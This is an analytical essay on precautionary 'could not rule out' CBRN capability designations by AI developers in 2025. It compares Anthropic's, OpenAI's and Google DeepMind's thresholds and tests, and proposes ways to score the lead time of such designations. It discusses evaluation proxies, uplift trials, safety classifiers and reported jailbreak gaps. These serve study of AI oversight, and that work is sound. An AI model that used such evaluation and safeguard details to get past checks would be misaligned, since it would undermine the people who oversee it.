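# "Could not rule out" designations of AI capability: early warning, late detection or neither

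## Why developers designate models they cannot clear

A precautionary designation is an AI developer's decision to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold, without finding that it has, because tests could not rule it out. Anthropic made such a designation for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, OpenAI for ChatGPT agent on July 17 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1. All three companies worried that their models might help people with little expertise or few resources make biological or similar weapons, but none claimed to know that its model could.

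Developers run these tests partly to find out whether a model is dangerous before they release it. Whether an unclear result counts as a warning depends on what the tests measure and on what the developer has promised to do in response.

### Thresholds and proxies

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and at which it must strengthen its safeguards. All three companies had published their thresholds before the designations, Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

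| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "CBRN-3" | people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | creating or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them |
| OpenAI: "High" | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind: "CBRN uplift 1" | "a low-resourced actor" | a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |

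OpenAI's and Google's thresholds are close, but a model could cross one and fall short of the other. OpenAI measures the model's help against what someone could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Google measures it against what they could do without generative AI. Google's definition also concerns mass casualties, while OpenAI's covers known threats in general.

Each threshold describes uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than without it. Uplift depends on people, materials and laboratories as well as software, so nobody can measure it by testing the model alone. The direct test would be to compare novices trying to make a weapon with the model's help to novices trying without it, but no developer can run that experiment. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejected another way of finding out, which was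 to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before it settled on safeguards.

Evaluators therefore use proxies, tasks that stand in for parts of the forbidden one. Question sets are the easiest to run. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that evaluators used multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory protocols and cloning, and shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs so that chance and answer order would not decide the score. They also asked the model open-ended questions, and specialists judged whether its answers were accurate, complete and practical enough to act on. OpenAI organises its biological tests by the stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and includes tasks on troubleshooting laboratory processes. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker would and estimate how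 much it would have helped. Some developers also run uplift trials, in which people attempt a stand-in task with and without the model. Anthropic lists one on acquiring bioweapons among its tests of Claude Opus 4.

A high score on a proxy does not prove that a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind reasons that a model that cannot answer the multiple-choice questions is less likely to cause severe harm, because the questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing such harm. A model that answers every question has shown knowledge, but an attacker would still need restricted materials, equipment and practical skill.

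A low score is better evidence, since it suggests the model lacks something, but it does not prove safety either, because the evaluators may have failed to draw out what the model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to prompt a model and better software to run it in. The link between doing well on proxy tests and being able to help build a weapon is also partly conjecture. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways".

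While models do badly on a proxy, a developer has some reason for reassurance. Once they do well, that reason is gone, but the developer still has no proof of danger. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to its policy, where it wrote of "a substantial period" in which models might be "not demonstrably close" to the threshold and the company would still be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

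### Who has to prove what

Suppose a test has 100 troubleshooting questions. Its designers believe that a model scoring under 50 would leave a novice stuck, and that one scoring over 90 would probably enable a novice to succeed. A new model scores 70, and from that score its developer can show neither that it is dangerous nor that it is safe. If the developer's rule is to add safeguards only on proof of danger, the model is released with ordinary protections, but if the rule is to add them unless there is proof of safety, it is released with stronger ones.

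A developer makes a rule-out when it states that its model is below a threshold. Under the stricter rule, it must support the rule-out with evidence, and if it cannot, it gives the model a precautionary designation.

Developers designate models they cannot clear because needless safeguards inconvenience users, while missing ones could contribute to a mass killing. Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might occasionally affect legitimate queries, and said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold. The day after the ChatGPT agent launch, Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security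 non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI in its *Risky Business* for choosing the "High" label "even without definitive evidence of risk".

This seems right as a guide to safeguards, but it has a drawback as a measurement, because the date of the designation depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. In the example, a developer with a more precise test might have cleared the model that scored 70, or might have found it dangerous. A developer with a much less precise test would have lost the ability to clear its models several releases earlier, and would have looked more vigilant as a result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raised a related doubt in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* after the release of Claude Opus 4. It asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the decision to activate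 the stronger protections.

### Three trigger rules

Anthropic's written policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. A model needed a full assessment once it was "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, which expresses better performance as an equivalent increase in training, or six months' worth of improvement in the techniques for getting results out of a model. Assessors had to map the plausible routes to harm, run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast how far the results might rise before the next full assessment.

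Anthropic could keep ordinary safeguards only if the evidence showed the model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Otherwise it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Requiring this margin allowed for the possibility that someone would modify or steal the model in the months after testing and make it more capable. A model designated under this rule may therefore have crossed the threshold, be just short of it, or be far below it without anyone being able to show that. In explaining the Claude Opus 4 decision, Anthropic added that the policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, so it could strengthen safeguards even if it had not failed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

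OpenAI's procedure is meant to establish whether a model has crossed the "High" capability threshold, which depends on whether it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders then weighs the scores alongside everything else it knows. Under the framework, the group can, for example, determine that the model has crossed the capability threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for "deep dive" research such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

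That list is open-ended, but nothing on it fits a model whose status is still unresolved at launch. The nearest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination. ChatGPT agent launched with its status unresolved. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of "High" and had chosen "a precautionary approach". OpenAI thus reached by judgment roughly the result that Anthropic's rule would have required. Outsiders have less basis for holding OpenAI to that result, however, because its framework does not specify how much doubt is enough and, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes, does not describe the capability tests in detail.

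Google deliberately placed a trigger below the danger level. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs) and runs "early warning evaluations" against them. Each set of evaluations has an alert threshold, a result that "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". The company calls the gap between the alert and the critical level its "safety buffer". After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually include stronger safeguards, but for a model that is still quite distant it may consist only of further assessment, so an alert does not commit Google to treating the model as dangerous.

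On paper, this is the clearest early-warning design of the three, because an alert that works as intended comes before the model reaches the critical level. In the first biological case, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1, but wrote in the same document that it "cannot rule out" that the model had also reached the critical level. If it had, there was no buffer left by the time of the alert.

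Two of these rulebooks have since changed, so the 2025 designations have to be read against the 2025 wording. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on April 2, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the next version of Google's framework to September 2025, a month after the Deep Think release. The current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the alert thresholds and adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. It also acknowledges that assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which applies to the earlier decisions as well.

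### Did the tests warn in time?

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) promised that Google would run its evaluations often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached". Lead time measures this notice as the number of days from the designation to the crossing date, which is the day the developer publicly released its first model that actually met the threshold, whether or not anyone knew it then. Lead time is positive if the designation came before the crossing date and negative if it came after.

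A developer's announcement could read the same whether the designation came early, late or with no lead time. In the invented test, suppose that the developer designated a model on the day of its release because it scored 70. Ninety days earlier, the developer had released and cleared a model that scored 48. The lead time depends on the score at which novices really begin to succeed. If that score is 80, neither model has reached it, and the designation is early by however long the developer takes to release one that does. If it is 65, the designated model is the first to reach it, and the lead time is zero. If it is 45, the test's designers were wrong about which scores were safe, the earlier model had already passed that point with ordinary protections, and the designation came 90 days late.

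With a true line at 65, the safeguards were in place on the first day anyone needed them, which is good for the public. But the evaluations gave no advance notice, and a developer that did not happen to have safeguards ready would have had to delay the release or go ahead without them.

It matters in practice whether a "could not rule out" designation counts as a timely warning. Google DeepMind, for example, reserves the right to test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress outruns the safety buffer, and past lead times are the obvious evidence of whether it has. Counting every precautionary designation as a success would make it look as though the buffers always held, while counting each as a miss would penalize developers for caution. Both approaches assign a date to a threshold crossing that nobody observed.

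## Three ways to score a precautionary designation

The lead time of a designation is a subtraction:

L = C − D

C is the crossing date and D is the designation date. D is public record, but a developer that makes a precautionary designation admits that it does not know C.

Each developer releases its models one at a time, so C can only fall on a release date and L can only take a few values. Suppose a developer releases three models in one year: Ash on January 1, Birch on May 1 and Cedar on October 1. It can rule out that Ash has crossed the capability threshold but can't rule this out for Birch, so it designates Birch on the day of release. In December an independent group tests Cedar without its safeguards and finds that it helps novices succeed at tasks they otherwise fail. Everyone accepts this as confirmation, meaning an affirmative finding that a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody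 has run the same trial with Ash or Birch, but everyone agrees that the models before Ash fell short.

| First model to cross | Days in internal use before release | L, from public release | L, from first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | −120 | −150 |
| Birch | 45 | 0 | −45 |
| Cedar | 40 | +153 | +113 |

The last column gives the results when a model is dated from the day the developer's own staff began using it. C becomes earlier and D doesn't change, so every lead time falls by the number of days the crossing model spent in-house. A designation on release day can then no longer score zero. If Birch was the first to cross, the developer designated it 45 days after staff began using it.

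For thresholds about novices and weapons, public release is the better starting date, because a novice outside the company cannot use a model that only employees can reach. For some other dangers, internal use is the better starting date. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) includes thresholds for models that speed up AI development itself, which a company could do with a model it never released. It also calls for security against theft, because someone who steals a model's weights, even before release, may be able to remove its safeguards.

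### Early warning

The best argument for counting Birch as an early warning is that its safeguards came before anyone had proof. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare protections against severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would call for them. Under the paper's approach, developers would typically use capability tests to argue that a model is unable to cause the harm and so needs no protections. Meanwhile, they can forecast when a model will reach the threshold and prepare protections in time. A developer that follows this plan adds safeguards once it can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm. Critics who want proof first are asking for the "wait and see" approach that OpenAI rejected.

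The thresholds themselves may also be low enough for a model to cross one some time before it helps anyone hurt people. Google DeepMind chose its critical levels to be conservative, and concedes that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

Someone who takes this view would give Birch a lead time of 153 days. They might even claim 214, the number of days from the designation to confirmation on December 1.

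The 214 days are easy to dismiss because they measure the time until proof. Proof of this kind nearly always arrives after the fact, since a trial with novices takes months to run, so a designation would look early even if Ash had crossed the threshold in January. The same mistake occurs with weather warnings. *Warning Verification Pitfalls Explained*, a blog series from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, includes an instalment on how a lack of reports can inflate lead time. If a storm turns severe at 3:10 and the first report of damage comes at 3:30, a warning issued at 3:00 appears to have given 30 minutes of lead time when it gave only ten.

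The claim of 153 days is more serious, but it needs evidence that Birch was below the threshold, and the developer designated Birch because it had no such evidence. Acting without waiting for proof shows that the developer was careful, but it doesn't show whether the danger was already present.

### Late detection

The opposite argument is that the designation may come late. Evaluators can rule a model out only if they have tasks that a safe model fails and a dangerous one passes. When they cannot rule out Birch, their tasks no longer separate the two, and those tasks may have stopped doing so some time ago. Ash took the same tests in January. If it scored near the top of the scale, the developer may have cleared it on a narrow margin or on someone's judgment, and a better test might have shown that it had the capability.

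*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the security evaluation company Pattern Labs, sets a standard that supports this complaint. It recommends testing both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, so that evaluators can see a model approaching that level. It also says thresholds should be reasonably easy to resolve, meaning that experts looking at the results should agree on whether the model exceeds them. A precautionary designation fails that standard almost by definition, because the developer makes it when the results don't settle whether the model exceeds the threshold.

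On this view the lead time is −120 days, and the developer ought to reopen its rule-out of Ash.

It is hard to infer much from an inconclusive safety test, because a demanding test can fail to clear many cases that turn out fine. *Safety from Currency Crashes*, by Osband and Van Rijckeghem, looked for "safety zones", combinations of debt, reserves and other conditions under which no crash had ever occurred. When the method gave an all-clear, the risk of a crash was less than 1%. But over 1985 to 1998, it classified only 47% of the tranquil cases in a sample of emerging markets as safe or near-safe on a 12-month horizon, while the other 53% failed the test even though no crash followed.

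AI tests are also likely to saturate early, because a model can master the question sets well before it can guide a novice through laboratory work. The late-detection reading therefore needs an independent reason to doubt the earlier rule-out. A narrow margin in that rule-out would be one such reason, but a retest of Ash with harder tasks would be much better.

### Neither

D is the date of a decision, and a developer can change when it makes a decision without learning anything about its model. Tornado forecasting provides an example. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, studied 31 years of American warnings. They measured separately how well forecasters could tell which storms would produce tornadoes and how much evidence forecasters demanded before issuing a warning. Forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance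 in 2011, but 50% in 2016. The change began abruptly in 2012, after calls to reduce false alarms, and the pattern of errors was consistent with forecasters demanding more evidence while their skill stayed the same.

A developer that changes its burden of proof moves D in the same way. If the invented developer had required proof of danger, it would have released Birch with ordinary protections and designated Cedar in December, though none of the three models would have been any more or less dangerous. This is the argument for treating a precautionary designation as a policy decision made in what Anthropic has called a "zone of ambiguity", rather than as a detection of any kind.

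The other ground for "neither" is that C, the crossing date, is unknown. Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning that the date is known only to lie before, after or between certain dates. The trial of Cedar shows that C is no later than October 1, and the weakness of the models before Ash shows that it is no earlier than January 1. On current evidence, L could therefore be −120, 0 or +153.

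It is fair to object that this is too comfortable for developers. If precautionary designations never count, a developer can have no bad record, and it has little reason to go back and test an old model whose result might embarrass it. The answer is to treat "unknown" as a provisional score and say what would change it. If novices fail with Birch in a good trial, the lead time is +153 days. If they succeed with Birch and fail with Ash, it is zero. If they succeed with Ash, it is −120. (This assumes that each model is at least as capable at the task as the one before, which is usual but not guaranteed.)

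"Neither" is the most defensible score for a designation with no later evidence, provided that it is reported with the possible values of L. A score of "early" or "late" assigns a particular date to the crossing, and that date needs supporting evidence.

### When the lead time is zero

Suppose the trials are done and show that Birch was the first model to cross the capability threshold. Its developer acted at release, which is the purpose of testing a model beforehand. If the safeguards worked, the public could hardly have wanted more from the test.

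A precautionary designation can be useful even with no lead time, because the developer can postpone its launch until the safeguards are ready. A tornado warning with no lead time is nearly worthless, since people need minutes to reach shelter.

Still, a zero is a poor result for a system meant to warn before the threshold is reached. Kaminsky (2000) writes in *Currency and Banking Crises* that if signs of economic distress multiplied only in the months close to a crisis, they would be at best a "coincident indicator", one that moves along with the event. In her data the signs appeared earlier, and were almost as numerous in the first six months of the two years before a currency crisis as in the last six.

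So a zero is a success for protection but a failure for forecasting, and Google's promise of notice before a threshold is reached is a promise about forecasting. A second measure, notice, helps to separate the two. It is the number of days between the developer's first public statement that the threshold was near and the designation. If the invented developer wrote on March 1 that its next model might cross the threshold, it gave 61 days' notice of Birch's designation on May 1, whatever the lead time turns out to be. Someone must have started building the safeguards before May 1 in any case, but a public statement lets outsiders check that the developer saw the need coming.

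However, notice cannot replace lead time. A developer could score well on notice by announcing every year that danger was near, even if its models had crossed the threshold before the first announcement.

### How forecasters average in the tornadoes they missed

Tornado forecasters have had to decide how to score late and missing warnings. Brooks and Correia sort tornadoes by whether a warning came before they formed, only while they were under way, or not at all. Until October 2007, the US National Weather Service gave every late or missing warning a lead time of zero and included those zeros in the average. Since then, it has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and given a zero to any segment without a warning. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, also includes all tornadoes without a warning in its definition of the official statistic.

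Under the older rule, the official average lead time is the share of tornadoes with advance warning multiplied by the average lead time for those tornadoes. From 1986 to 2011, forecasters gave about 18.8 minutes' warning when they warned in advance, with no significant trend, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from 26% to 70%. With lead time held at 18.8 minutes, that increase alone would have raised the official average from about 5 minutes to about 13. Brooks and Correia recommend looking at the two components separately.

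The Weather Service is right to count its misses, because an average over only the tornadoes it warned of would reward it for ignoring the difficult ones. A study of AI designations risks leaving out misses too if it starts from a list of designations, because the list would omit any developer that crossed a threshold without ever designating a model.

Scoring late warnings as zero works less well for AI, where late designations should get negative lead times. Brotzge and Erickson (2008), in *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times*, found that slightly more than 10% of the warnings from 2000 to 2004 came as the tornado formed or minutes afterwards. Tornadoes are so brief that treating a warning three minutes late like a warning at the start does little harm. But if Ash had crossed the threshold, anyone could have used a dangerous model with ordinary protections for 120 days.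 A score of zero would not distinguish that from the case in which Birch was the first to cross and the public was never exposed without safeguards.

### The 24-month window for currency crises

Warnings of currency crises pose a different problem, because they may come true much later or never. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed a system that monitors economic indicators such as exports and the exchange rate. When an indicator passes its threshold, the system signals that a crisis may occur within the next 24 months. The signal counts as good if a crisis occurs in that period and as a false alarm otherwise.

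*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes the scoring, which puts each month for each country into one of four cells.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

(C and D here are counts of months, not the dates in the lead-time formula.) The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false signal, B/(B+D), divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a good signal, A/(A+C). A lower ratio means a better indicator, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 or above is of no use. In Berg and Pattillo's data, the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend scored 0.25, and the growth rate of bank deposits scored 1.63.

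The length of the window is a convention. Kaminsky acknowledges that there is no generally accepted criterion for a "reasonable period of time" between signal and crisis, and she repeated her analysis with windows of 12 and 18 months. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) point out in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* that the window also does not distinguish a signal 12 months before a crisis from one a month before, so they separately tabulated how far ahead each indicator's first signal came.

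AI designations need a time window even more than currency signals do. A country may never have another crisis, but AI models keep improving, so almost any designation will eventually come true. Without a time limit, a developer could have designated a very weak chatbot and later claimed a lead time of several years. Two years would be a very long window, since a developer may release several models in a single year. A more natural window is the time until the next full round of tests, because Google's alert threshold is meant to flag a level that a model may reach before then. By that standard, the designation of Birch would have been a good signal if Cedar was the first to cross and the developer's next full tests came in October or later.

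Unlike evaluators, the economists defined a crisis in advance by a formula, as an unusually large combined fall in a currency and the country's reserves. Anyone with the monthly figures could check whether one had happened. Berg and Pattillo note that governments might respond to a signal and avert the crisis, which would make a good signal look false. Evaluators mostly avoid this problem because safeguards on a model do not remove its underlying ability, so testers can switch them off and still find out whether the model crossed the threshold. But a worried developer may delay its next release, and because C is a release date, the delay would lengthen the lead time.

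### Leaving out the unresolved cases

Dropping the unresolved designations and averaging the rest gives a wrong answer whenever the unresolved cases differ systematically from the resolved ones, as they probably do with AI.

In a hypothetical case, four developers each designate a model on the same day. All four designations are early, and the developers first release models that truly cross the capability threshold 60, 120, 400 and 500 days later, so the true average lead time is 270 days. An analyst who looks on day 200 sees only the first two crossings, which average 90 days, because the other two have not happened yet. Scoring the missing cases as zero, as forecasters do with missed tornadoes, would lower the average further, to 45 days.

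The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the true lead times are −300, −100, +50 and +150 days. The negative ones can be found only by retesting old models, which developers often withdraw. If nobody retests them, the analyst averages the two positive cases and reports a lead of 100 days, when the four designations were actually 50 days late on average.

Berg and Pattillo faced a version of this problem when they asked what an economist using the signals method could have known in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis. The 24-month window was still open for every month after April 1995, so they estimated the thresholds only on data through that month. The cutoff excludes recent months whether or not a crisis has already followed, so it does not favor either answer. Applying it to AI would mean waiting for the window to close on every designation, and someone would still have to run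 the trials. With only a few cases, it is simpler to list each one with its possible values instead of computing an average.

### What counts as one case

The unit for lead time is each developer's first designation for each threshold. After the invented developer designates Birch, it will probably apply the same safeguards to Cedar and its successors without much further argument. Counting each of those later designations as a new warning would count one decision four or five times and give the most weight to the developer that releases models most often. Biological and cyber thresholds count separately, because a developer can be early on one and late on the other. A higher threshold in the same field also counts separately.

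The choice of unit alone can change the result. Since 2007 the Weather Service has measured detection by the percentage of each tornado's minutes that a warning covered, giving every tornado equal weight. Missing a one-minute tornado therefore lowers the score twice as much as missing half of a 20-minute tornado. When Brooks and Correia weighted every minute equally instead, the detection rate was about 0.05 higher. The closest precedent for counting first designations is the table by Reinhart and colleagues, which shows how far ahead of a crisis each indicator first signalled, whether or not it continued to signal afterwards.

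### The developer who always designates

A developer could guarantee itself a record of never being late by designating every model it makes. But the designations would give the public no information, and users would face needless restrictions for years. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can also reduce trust in the evaluators, which they will need when a real danger appears.

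The noise-to-signal ratio reveals the flaw in this strategy. An indicator that signals every month catches every crisis, so A/(A+C) is 1, but it also signals in every quiet month, so B/(B+D) is 1 too. The ratio is therefore 1, the point at which an indicator becomes useless.

Less extreme strategies trade missed events against false alarms. Berg and Pattillo tested the method on data from May 1995 to December 1997, first raising an alarm only when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 50%. This produced six alarms, one of them false, but caught only 4% of the pre-crisis months. Lowering the threshold to 25% caught 25% of those months but produced 83 alarms, 52 of them false. Choosing between the thresholds requires some view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. IDA, the US Institute for Defense Analyses, found a similar imbalance in tornado warnings. The Weather Service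 had met its false-alarm goal in nine of 12 years but consistently fell short on detection and lead time, so looking at only one of those measures would have been misleading.

Any report of a lead time for an AI designation should therefore include the developer's false alarms, meaning designations of models that were below the threshold when no later model crossed it within the chosen window. Three or four designations are far too few for a meaningful ratio, and some of the false alarms will be as hard to verify as the crossings. Until there are more cases, the most useful check is to ask what changed between the last rule-out and the designation.

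Ash and Birch could both have taken the troubleshooting test from the earlier example, where scores below 50 were supposedly safe. If Ash scored 30 and Birch scored 85 under the same conditions, the developer was responding to a large change in its models, and its rule-out of Ash looks sound. If Ash scored 49 and Birch 51, the rule-out was fragile, and Ash should be retested before anyone credits the developer with good timing. If evaluators found a better way to prompt the models between January and May, and Ash would also have scored 80 with the new method, that would be real evidence for late detection, though not proof. If both models scored 40 and the developer had tightened its policy, D reflects only the date of that policy change.

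## Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first signalled that it might make a "could not rule out" designation when it released an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24, 2025. It had ruled out the possibility that 3.7 Sonnet had reached the CBRN-3 capability threshold, so it released the model with its ordinary safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). But the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report released with the model, described "a substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model might need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

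Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards on May 22, 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether the designation came late depends on whether 3.7 Sonnet really was below the threshold.

### The February rule-out

Anthropic ran two controlled trials of how much 3.7 Sonnet helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Graders from Deloitte, a consulting firm, scored the plans. External participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic put the uplift, the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it, at about 2.1×.

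Anthropic judged these numbers by the ratio and by the average score. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8× acceptable and one of 5× or more a significant additional risk, so 3.7 Sonnet passed by that measure. For the average score, it had registered in advance that 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. Both assisted groups averaged between 50% and 80%, though one employee scored 91%.

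The other tests were mixed too. On a long virology exercise with 13 subtasks, Anthropic would have taken a score below 50% as ruling the threshold out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. The model scored 69.7%, which the company acknowledged did neither. Anthropic's case for clearing 3.7 Sonnet rested largely on the model's mistakes. Every plan in the trials, including the best, contained critical errors, and Deloitte's experts found that the model still made errors that would have prevented real-world success.

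The rule-out was therefore a judgment on conflicting evidence. Anthropic wrote that the first results "revealed complex patterns". It also wrote that its testers and an internal team of critics argued over several rounds before the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the decision.

### Safeguards before results

After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before it might have to apply the safeguards, and that it expected to need practice refining them. It got some of that practice by offering outside researchers rewards for breaking the new defenses on the older model, 3.7 Sonnet.

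This order of events weakens the designation as a measurement. If Anthropic had already decided to use ASL-3 safeguards, the designation date, D, was simply the day it launched Opus 4, and would probably have been the same if the model had scored no better than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new models instead attributes the decision to tests that could not rule the threshold out. Both accounts can be true, since a very clear rule-out might have changed the plan, but the tests that prompted Anthropic to act were the ones it ran on 3.7 Sonnet.

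### What changed between the models

On May 22, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and the less capable Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 safeguards. It had run the same tests on both models and compared them with 3.7 Sonnet.

The new uplift trial worked much like the old one. Groups of eight to ten external participants had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Deloitte had updated its scoring rubric since February and, using the new version, put 3.7 Sonnet's uplift at 1.53× instead of about 2.1×.

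| Test | What would have worried Anthropic | 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | above 2.8×, and especially 5× or more | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.50 or more, and especially above 0.80 | slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.50 or more, and especially above 0.80 | slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Bioweapons knowledge | matching experts on 27 of 33 questions | 18 | 17 | 17 |
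| Evading the screening of DNA orders | a workable design that also evades screening | failed | failed | failed |
| Virology questions with images | the expert average of 22.1% | above | above | above |

The uplift trial deserves the most weight because it measured what people could do with the model. Opus 4's 2.53× was within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, yet the company judged it too close to the limit for a rule-out. The arithmetic supports that caution. With a control average of 25%, an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group fell seven points short of that, and Anthropic reported its average as 63% ± 13%. In groups this small, a few unusually good plans could have carried the result over the line. (An uplift of 5× would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic also set an alternative upper limit of 0.8, which seems to be the 80% average from February.)

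In the long virology tasks, the model had to work on its own, using software tools, to complete stages of acquiring a virus. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold at which Anthropic would rule the capability in. However, that score was the best of five attempts, and most of the improvement over earlier models was in designing molecular sequences, with less in writing laboratory protocols.

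Expert red-teaming also provided evidence against ruling out the capability. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a bioweapon. Several outside partners told Anthropic that the model "performed qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before.

Other results suggested less risk. Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of the 33 knowledge questions, no better than its predecessors, although Anthropic considered this test unreliable because it depended on human graders. (The company reported 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in February and 18 in May.) Opus 4 could not produce a DNA design that both worked and evaded screening. On a set of laboratory-skills questions, it reached human level in three of four areas, and the threshold was all four. Every participant in the uplift trial, including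 those using Opus 4, still made critical errors, and the red-teamers thought the model's own errors would have stopped many attackers. The virology questions with images did not help settle the matter, because even 3.7 Sonnet had outscored the experts.

These tests were unlikely to show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic concentrated in May on tests that could rule this out. It described "rule-in" tests, which can show that a model has crossed the threshold, as much harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

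Anthropic also relied on judgment to clear Sonnet 4. Both of the model's virology scores were above the rule-out mark, so those scores alone could not justify clearing it. Anthropic based the decision on Sonnet 4's smaller uplift, red-teamers' finding that it was similar to 3.7 Sonnet, and the gap between it and Opus 4. The uplift trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, but Anthropic did not expect further testing to change the outcome.

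### Were the safeguards ready?

Critics complained that Anthropic had changed its commitments around the time of the release. This affects the designation's score only if Anthropic lowered its requirements to fit unfinished safeguards, because a designation provides no protection until the safeguards work.

Anthropic says the main safeguards were in place at launch. The most important were classifiers, separate language models that check what users send and what Opus 4 writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. When Anthropic reran its biology prompts with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. To prevent thieves from taking the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access.

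The safeguards had gaps. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also applied to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them. The limits on how fast data could leave its systems were preliminary, and the company said it still needed better protection against sophisticated insiders. It conceded that the first version of the safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect".

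The gaps weaken any claim that the public was fully protected from the first day, especially against theft. They don't affect the lead time, which doesn't measure the quality of safeguards. A developer could therefore score well with safeguards that existed mostly on paper. That description would be unfair to Anthropic in May 2025, since it had already subjected its classifiers to extensive attack, but it was only partly ready.

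### A year without an answer

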